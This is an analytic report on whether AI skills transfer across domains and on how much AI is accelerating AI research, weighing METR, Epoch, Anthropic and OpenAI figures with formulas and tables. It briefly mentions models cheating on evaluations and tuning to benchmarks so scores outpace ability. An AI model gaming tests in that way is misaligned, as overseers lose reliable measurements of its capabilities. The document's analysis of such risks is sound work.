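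The second reason is weaker than it looks, because steady improvement can produce a spike. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Exploiting a flaw often requires many correct steps in a row, so a general gain in reliability could look like a sudden new ability.

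But the same gain should then have helped just as much with long programming tasks. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. The model was much further above AISI's own trend for security. These results support Millidge, although both organisations had too few long tasks to measure the model properly.

Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than Millidge's guess because Anthropic knows how it trained the model. But the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. "Did not explicitly train" could mean that Anthropic made no special effort on security for this model, while its usual mixture of training tasks already included some security problems. A larger training run would then have given the model more practice on them.

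### A model without security training

Claude Opus 5 is a better test, because Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Anthropic compared both models with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
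| Attempts that turned a known browser flaw into a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Realistic multi-stage security scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The first two columns are the best evidence here for transfer. Opus 5 was about six times as likely as Opus 4.8 to produce a working exploit, although Anthropic says neither model was trained on security tasks. If that is right, the improvement must have come from gains in other abilities, most likely programming and persistence. The effect is much bigger than most of the small-model experiments found, but programming and security are closely related fields.

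AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as both Mythos models at attacking small, poorly protected networks, according to Anthropic's system card. It completed the simulated company attack in eight of ten attempts. So even if Anthropic used targeted training for Mythos Preview, Opus 5 reached a similar level on this test about three months later, apparently without such training.

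Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. General coding ability may transfer better to finding flaws, which is close to the debugging that coding agents practise constantly, than to exploiting them, which is more specialised. Mythos 5 may also have had extra training in exploiting flaws. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz agrees that the lack of security training explains part of the gap, but suspects that model size also matters. A larger model may gain most on the hardest tasks. Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 5, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from training and how much from size.

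### Photographs and forecasts

OpenAI's o3 is good at GeoGuessr, but this skill may not have come from training in other domains. If it did, it would be a more interesting case than security, because locating photographs has less in common with programming. But OpenAI could easily have trained o3 on this task directly, since a program can score a guess by its distance from the true location. Older models were almost as good, perhaps because they had learned what different places look like from the images and captions in their general training data. In that case, o3's reasoning may have helped it use this knowledge, but the skill would not have come from practice in mathematics or code.

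GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, may be a case of failed transfer. Willison (2026) notes in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the model is about the same size as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, so any improvement probably came from training. A table in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2* shows its score on a difficult programming benchmark rising from 58.4 to 62.1.

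It is unclear whether forecasting also improved between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. *FutureSim*, by Goel, Chandak and colleagues, tests forecasting by taking an AI agent through the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. The agent reads the news published by each date and updates its probabilities for 330 questions, such as who will become prime minister of Nepal. According to an informal remark, apparently from the same researchers, GLM-5.2 did no better than GLM-5.1. But the published results include only GLM-5.1, so there are no scores or error margins for checking this claim.

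Even if the claim is right, it is not a clean example of coding gains failing to spread. The gain in programming was only 3.7 points, so there may have been little to transfer. GLM-5.2 also improved in other areas, rising from 31 to 40.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. The result may instead show that a model can improve at mathematics, science and code together while its forecasting stays the same. That would count against a deep world and suggest that forecasting depends on abilities that the usual tests don't measure.

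### What counts as untrained?

All these cases depend on what the models were trained on, and their developers reveal little about that. Anthropic describes the training data for Opus 5 only as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and data that other models generated. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

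A model can learn a skill even if its company did not train it on that skill. It may have read thousands of articles about security without ever receiving a reward for a security task. It may have practised debugging, which uses many of the same skills, or learned from text that a more skilled model wrote. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so its web data could include detailed discussions of what that model had done. Each possibility is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it did not train the skill, but would make the skill weaker evidence that practice in one domain produces ability in a distant one.

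Comparing two otherwise identical copies of a model, only one of them trained on security tasks, would give a much clearer answer. The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 resembles this experiment, but outsiders do not know whether Mythos 5 was trained on security tasks or how else the two models differ.

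## How much AI research can AI systems already do?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they launch, monitor and repair many of the experiments. People still choose most of the research questions and decide what the results mean. To become broadly superhuman by improving AI research, AI will have to take over those decisions too, or at least help people make them much faster.

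OpenAI uses a framework from Epoch AI that divides research into six steps: deciding what to work on, designing a study, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news article by 龙 on the company's figures, reports that agents' output rose at every step from January to August 2026. Output rose most in code for research and infrastructure, by 198,200 tokens per researcher per day, and rose by 133,100 for launching, monitoring and debugging runs.

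Agents wrote very little about what to work on or whether to stop a project, but these decisions take few words. One sentence can set the direction of a project that then needs a million tokens of code. The figures therefore show which tasks agents write the most for, and these may not be the tasks where agents affect the research most.

### Coding and running experiments

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

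An intern that can do such tasks may still fail at many of them. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

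These results cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, the success rate for all research tasks of the same length would be lower. OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. In the same OpenAI data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, according to The Rundown AI.

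A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% time horizon of about three hours at most. METR estimated a working week for GPT-6 Astra, more than ten times as long. The two figures may be for different models, but the gap is similar to the one Ramez Naam found between METR's tasks and real work.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that agents run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as agents doing three days' work, which is easy to misread because the figure measures only running time. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

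By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to 龙. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. The August figures use the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but the spending is still good evidence that OpenAI finds agents useful. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but researchers had more computing power too, and OpenAI warned against attributing the whole increase to agents.

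### METR's tests of research judgement

METR's capability update of November 20, 2026 covers both checkable work and work that requires judgement. Kinniment and colleagues gave models the long software tasks behind the working-week horizon, as well as more open-ended tasks that people had to grade.

In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. This requires deciding which ability is worth measuring, predicting how a model might cheat, and finding problems that are neither trivial nor impossible. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

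Models are nevertheless improving at designing evaluations. METR rated designs from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use. The graders also know which evaluations METR already has and which it still needs, so a talented new employee might do badly at first too. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. One reason is probably that each grade takes an expert's time, whereas a computer can check thousands of programs overnight.

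METR (2026) found the same contrast within a single model when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

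METR's later tests of Anthropic's models included three tasks that cover different parts of research:

- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests conceptual reasoning, using arguments that already have ratings.
- Sunlight, which METR (2026) used for Claude Mythos 5.1, asks an agent to do open-ended research and write a report.

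Claude Mythos 5.2 did very well on the speedrun, which was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions partly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

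P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but on tasks with checkable results, where somebody had already decided what would count as success. This could be compatible with METR's results, because models may be good at choosing an experiment when they have a clear target and still be bad at choosing the target.

The last steps in OpenAI's list, analysing and communicating results, are closer to the work of Epoch AI's staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model that fails this demanding standard could still save an employee hours of work.

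### AI that speeds up AI training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early example of AI improving the code that trains AI. Engineers give it a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models generate changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for more changes.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel (a small program that runs on AI chips) that handled some of the matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the calculation into parts, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

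Judging from these two numbers, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the kernel's running time to zero, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. A 1% saving is still valuable when a company trains very large models, and engineers can repeat the process on other kernels. But people chose the kernel, decided how to score it and deployed the result.

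### Anthropic's 90% and 26%

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This figure measures who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do, how long people spent reviewing it, or whether anyone needed it. An engineer might describe a program in detail, reject three versions and accept the fourth, and Claude would still count as the author. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work in this way.

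The share of code that AI writes is also hard to convert into a gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several things that people call uplift. A company's serial uplift is four if it would be equally happy with its AI tools or with employees who did everything four times as fast without AI. Parallel uplift compares AI with having more employees. Doubling the staff helps less than doubling everyone's speed, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Neither kind of uplift can be inferred from the share of code that AI writes. If AI writes 90% of the lines but they are the easy ones, the engineers may still spend most of their time on the other 10%.

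Anthropic's other figure covers more than coding. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude could also have helped with the work that people led.

This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overlook mistakes that Claude also tends to make. They can rate only work that leaves a record, which excludes most hallway conversations. A quarter of the work could also account for much more or less than a quarter of its value. The increase over six months is probably more reliable than the estimated level, if the raters applied the same standard throughout.

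### Does AI save researchers time?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But people may still misjudge how much AI helps them, and many later estimates depend on their judgement.

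The follow-up trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but by then the design no longer worked well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two problems. Developers held back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, so the trial missed the work on which AI helped most. Many also ran several agents at once, which can raise output even when each task takes longer. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours without AI. With four agents working side by side, each task takes four hours, but the developer finishes four tasks in that time instead of two.

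In METR's November pilot, people tried to speed up a fine-tuning program. The pilot avoided both problems because everyone worked on the same task and METR counted only the hours each person spent actively working.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The survey separated speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person produces with AI). For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. The gain in speed is large, but the gain in value is small, because the dashboard doesn't matter much to the project and the researcher wouldn't have spent two days on it.

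| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, March 2026 | 3 times |
| Value, March 2026 (three different questions) | 1.4–2 times |
| Value, March 2025 (recalled a year later) | 1.3 times |
| Value, March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 times |

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

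When METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, the median answer was 29% of salary. This suggests that respondents value the tools. But employers receive most of the benefit of extra output, so an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of that benefit.

### From eight times the code to more than twice the research

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research without relying on researchers' own impressions of their productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that AI had probably more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

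He started with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

R = C^a × N^(1 − a)

Here R is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work, such as thinking, reading and discussing results. All three are relative to their levels before AI. The exponent a is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa put at about half. If C rises to 8 and N stays at 1, R is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. R depends heavily on a, and would be about 1.9 if researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding.

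The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of everything else. For example, a researcher who can't work out which of five methods is best might write code to test them all. Kwa therefore also considered cases in which this substitution is harder or easier. He used a more general formula with a parameter σ, which is higher when code and other work can replace each other more easily. He assumed that researchers divide their time in the best possible way, and started from the fact that code output had risen eightfold. His equations give these results:

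| σ | Required speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily coding can substitute for other research work. If substitution is hard, coding must have become extremely fast to produce so much code, and researchers now spend the time they saved on other work. If substitution is easy, a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code, because researchers spend most of their day coding.

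But the result changes if every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. With a fixed mix, the bottleneck is as strong as possible, and the uplift is

uplift = 1 / ((1 − s)/n + s/c)

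where s is the share of time that coding used to take, c is the speed-up in coding and n is the speed-up in everything else. A project that took ten days, five of them coding, now takes five days plus five eighths of a day if coding becomes eight times as fast. That is an uplift of 1.8.

| Share of time once spent coding | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding takes no time | Coding 8 times as fast, other work twice as fast |
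|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

If coding used to take half of research time, making it instant would at most double the speed of research. Doubling the speed of the other work helps far more than any further speed-up in coding, which is why METR's results on research judgement matter so much.

Kwa takes the eightfold increase in code as evidence that the mix of coding and other research work is flexible, because with a fixed mix researchers would lack the other work needed to use that much code. The increase could also mean that most of the new code is of little use. Kwa assumes that researchers would not waste their time on such code, but they may write it because it is easy, enjoyable or visible to managers.

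The quality of the code therefore matters as much as the quantity. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's first formula gives an uplift of 2.1. One of his colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

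Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. He doesn't think newer models are much wordier than those of late 2025. This is a good argument about length, but it doesn't rule out a growing amount of code that nobody needed. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His calculation leaves out any help AI gives with other work, and including it would raise the uplift.

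Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's serial uplift in April 2026 was only about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though Redwood Research describes this as a low-confidence guess. Even an accurate figure would not show how much faster AI itself improves, because experiments also need computing power.

The amount of code has since become harder to interpret. In its October filing, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The baseline differs from Kwa's, so output did not necessarily grow more than fivefold in a single quarter. But by his first formula, 45 times as much code would mean a 6.7-fold uplift, close to the sevenfold uplift that Karthik Tadepalli found implausible. More likely, the amount of code is now growing much faster than its value.

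## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

AI is probably already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. METR looked at how quickly the models' scores were rising rather than how much code the company wrote, because a company can write 45 times as much code without producing better models any sooner. The public evidence that scores are rising faster than before is fairly good, but Anthropic has kept most of the evidence about the cause secret.

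### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

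In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it saw, which includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), the training compute used in each domain, scores of unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts of a future model's results. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

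METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers. It could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

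Mowshowitz thinks the published figures are only the part of the case that METR was allowed to share, and that the full case is stronger. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure about it, so even the full report might not settle the question.

### From a steeper line to a pace multiplier

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a score and a date, so METR can compare the slope of a line through the models from March 2024 to October 2025 with the slope since then. The pace multiplier is

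m = s₂ / s₁

where s₁ is the earlier slope in points per year and s₂ is the later one. METR's estimate of m is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. If m is 1.9, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, so Anthropic's models gained in one year what used to take almost two.

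This ratio measures the pace of progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress in both periods, which nobody can check directly. METR therefore repeated the calculation with other reasonable methods and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean the pace had barely changed. The 95% interval is narrower because it accounts for chance variation in the scores but not for the possibility that METR's main method is wrong.

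The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. He thinks that with only public models, someone could still have argued that scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

A single jump in scores can look like faster progress. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, but halfway through one year a company releases an unusually large model that adds another 10. A line fitted to that year's models would rise by 25 points or more, and the next year's line would rise by 15 again.

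dprkay tested this idea and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. These are informal fits to a small number of models with large error bars. They suggest that part of the 1.9 could be a jump, but some acceleration remains even then. dprkay's own guess is that the pace is now about twice the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

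METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. One is that Anthropic's scores understated how fast its models were improving before October 2025, which would make the true change in pace smaller than 1.9. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores may distort the comparison, and 1.9 could be the better figure for Anthropic.

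METR judges, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds much broader. A model could be improving twice as fast at programming and mathematics while its judgement about which research to pursue improves at the old rate.

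### How 80% becomes 1.7

A steeper trend doesn't show what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 combines that share with the measured pace.

The simplest way to combine them is to take 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Another method treats the causes as factors to be multiplied. AI's factor is then 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, and all other causes contribute a factor of 1.14. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8 by the first method and 1.74 by the second. The arithmetic behind the result of about 1.7 is therefore sound with either method.

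However, the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the acceleration now. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If AI's contribution grew during the year, as dprkay's guess suggests, the present pace could be above 1.9 and AI's effect on it above 1.7, while AI's average effect over the year would be smaller. A forecaster who extends the trend needs to know whether 1.7 is the current effect or the average, because a speed-up that is still growing implies much earlier dates than one that has been constant for a year.

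### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation starts from effective compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, the whole acceleration has to come from better software. Let f be the fraction of earlier progress that came from software, and P the new overall pace. Software then has to improve k times as fast as before, where

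k = (P − 1 + f) / f

Doubling the overall pace requires software progress to speed up by a factor of k = 3 if software used to provide half of the progress, and k = 2.5 if it provided two thirds. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5–3, which she widens to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so multiplying labour by four only doubles the pace of software progress. Speeding up progress by a factor of k therefore takes k squared times as much labour, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

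An uplift of 10 in this sense is very large. Cotra compares it to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which she thinks fits surprisingly well. The following table uses the formulas in reverse to calculate the overall pace implied by estimates of uplift. It leaves out the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, which would lower every result.

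| Labour uplift | Source of the estimate | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.0 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, informal reports, autumn 2026 | 3.5 | 2.2–2.6 |

Only the staff's latest reports imply that the pace has doubled. Kwa's (2026) estimate, which others at METR dispute, would put Anthropic near the bottom of METR's plausible range. Some of the difference must come from timing, because Anthropic's researchers had better AI models in October than in the spring. But staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. If the true uplift is well below 10, either Cotra's model understates the effect of labour or something besides labour sped up Anthropic's progress.

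### Computing power, staff and better methods

The most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is training compute, since a company that suddenly trained much larger models would get better ones without any help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted the detailed evidence. dprkay wonders whether this conclusion rules out a jump in compute from one model to another. Mythos Preview could have had as much training compute as the long-term trend predicts while the smaller Opus models after it had less, which would explain why Mythos Preview seemed so far ahead of them.

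Computing power for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour and experiment compute stays the same, software progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles experiment compute, as Tadepalli would expect, software progress doubles. The extra labour alone then accounts for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half.

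His explanation would also help to reconcile METR's result with the lower estimates of uplift, without assuming that researchers work ten times as fast. If experiment compute grows in proportion to labour, a labour uplift of 2.5 makes software progress 2.5 times as fast instead of 1.6. By Cotra's formula for k, the overall pace would then be 1.75 to 2 times the old one, again ignoring that ideas get harder to find.

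But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, which are weak evidence of what the company did. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) assumes instead that labour has accelerated and computing power has not. Tadepalli's division of credit is also debatable. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power only because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Separating labour from computing power still matters for forecasting, because AI labour can keep growing as models improve, while a company can't keep multiplying its computing power for experiments unless it buys more chips or takes them from other uses.

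Hiring may have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. However, steady hiring can't explain a steeper line, because it would have raised scores before October 2025 too. Either hiring sped up or the new employees were unusually good, if hiring is the explanation.

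Better training methods can also accelerate progress. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox links the faster growth of METR's time horizons since 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which came long before AI did much research. METR's baseline for Anthropic already includes the first of those models, so their arrival can't by itself explain a further acceleration from October 2025, but a large expansion of RL after that date could.

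Davidson believes RL made some of the recent progress easier to achieve. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. If it was RL, the effect may soon fade. dprkay suspects that RL already uses so much of the training compute that its share can't double again.

Finally, scores can rise faster than ability. Anthropic may have trained its newer models on more tasks that resemble the benchmarks behind AECI. METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make this less of a concern. But tuning could still have steepened the slope if Anthropic began to do more of it. Results on tasks that no developer had seen would be better evidence.

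Davidson points out that anyone who thinks AI contributed little to the acceleration must conclude that the same research effort now produces more progress than it used to. He thinks AI has become much more useful to researchers than he had realised, and that research effort also produces slightly more progress than he had thought. He takes the doubled pace as evidence against the view that a lack of experiment compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour. That evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew as well.

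### Anthropic's risk reports

METR had criticised Anthropic's treatment of this subject before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised the argument for it, which relied on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

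METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. Its more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which readers could see.

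By August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was significantly speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

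Anthropic's public wording was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the uncertainty is too large for that difference to mean anything, and a reader would naturally have imagined a figure well below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

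### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

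In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

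METR's measurements are compatible with both positions, because its AECI interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes paces above and below 2. The policy counts expected progress, so Anthropic can act before the evidence is conclusive. The policy's second condition is also fairly easy to meet. AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but it doesn't have to double the pace on its own, so an AI contribution of 1.7 could be enough.

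Others besides Anthropic and METR raised their estimates quickly. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly by how many people were surprised. He notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Anthropic had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

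### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has described its researchers' work in detail, but this mostly shows how much they use AI. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured the growth in that use by valuing it at the prices outside customers pay. AI progress isn't doubling every month, so most of the extra use must bring much smaller gains. OpenAI wrote in September that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from matching such figures. It still thought that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

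In November, OpenAI measured its research output by lines of code, number of experiments and its own version of the ECI. Only its version of the ECI could produce a pace multiplier like METR's, because the other two measures count work rather than improvement in the models. Ramez Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal time horizon, so Anthropic's acceleration may not extend to OpenAI.

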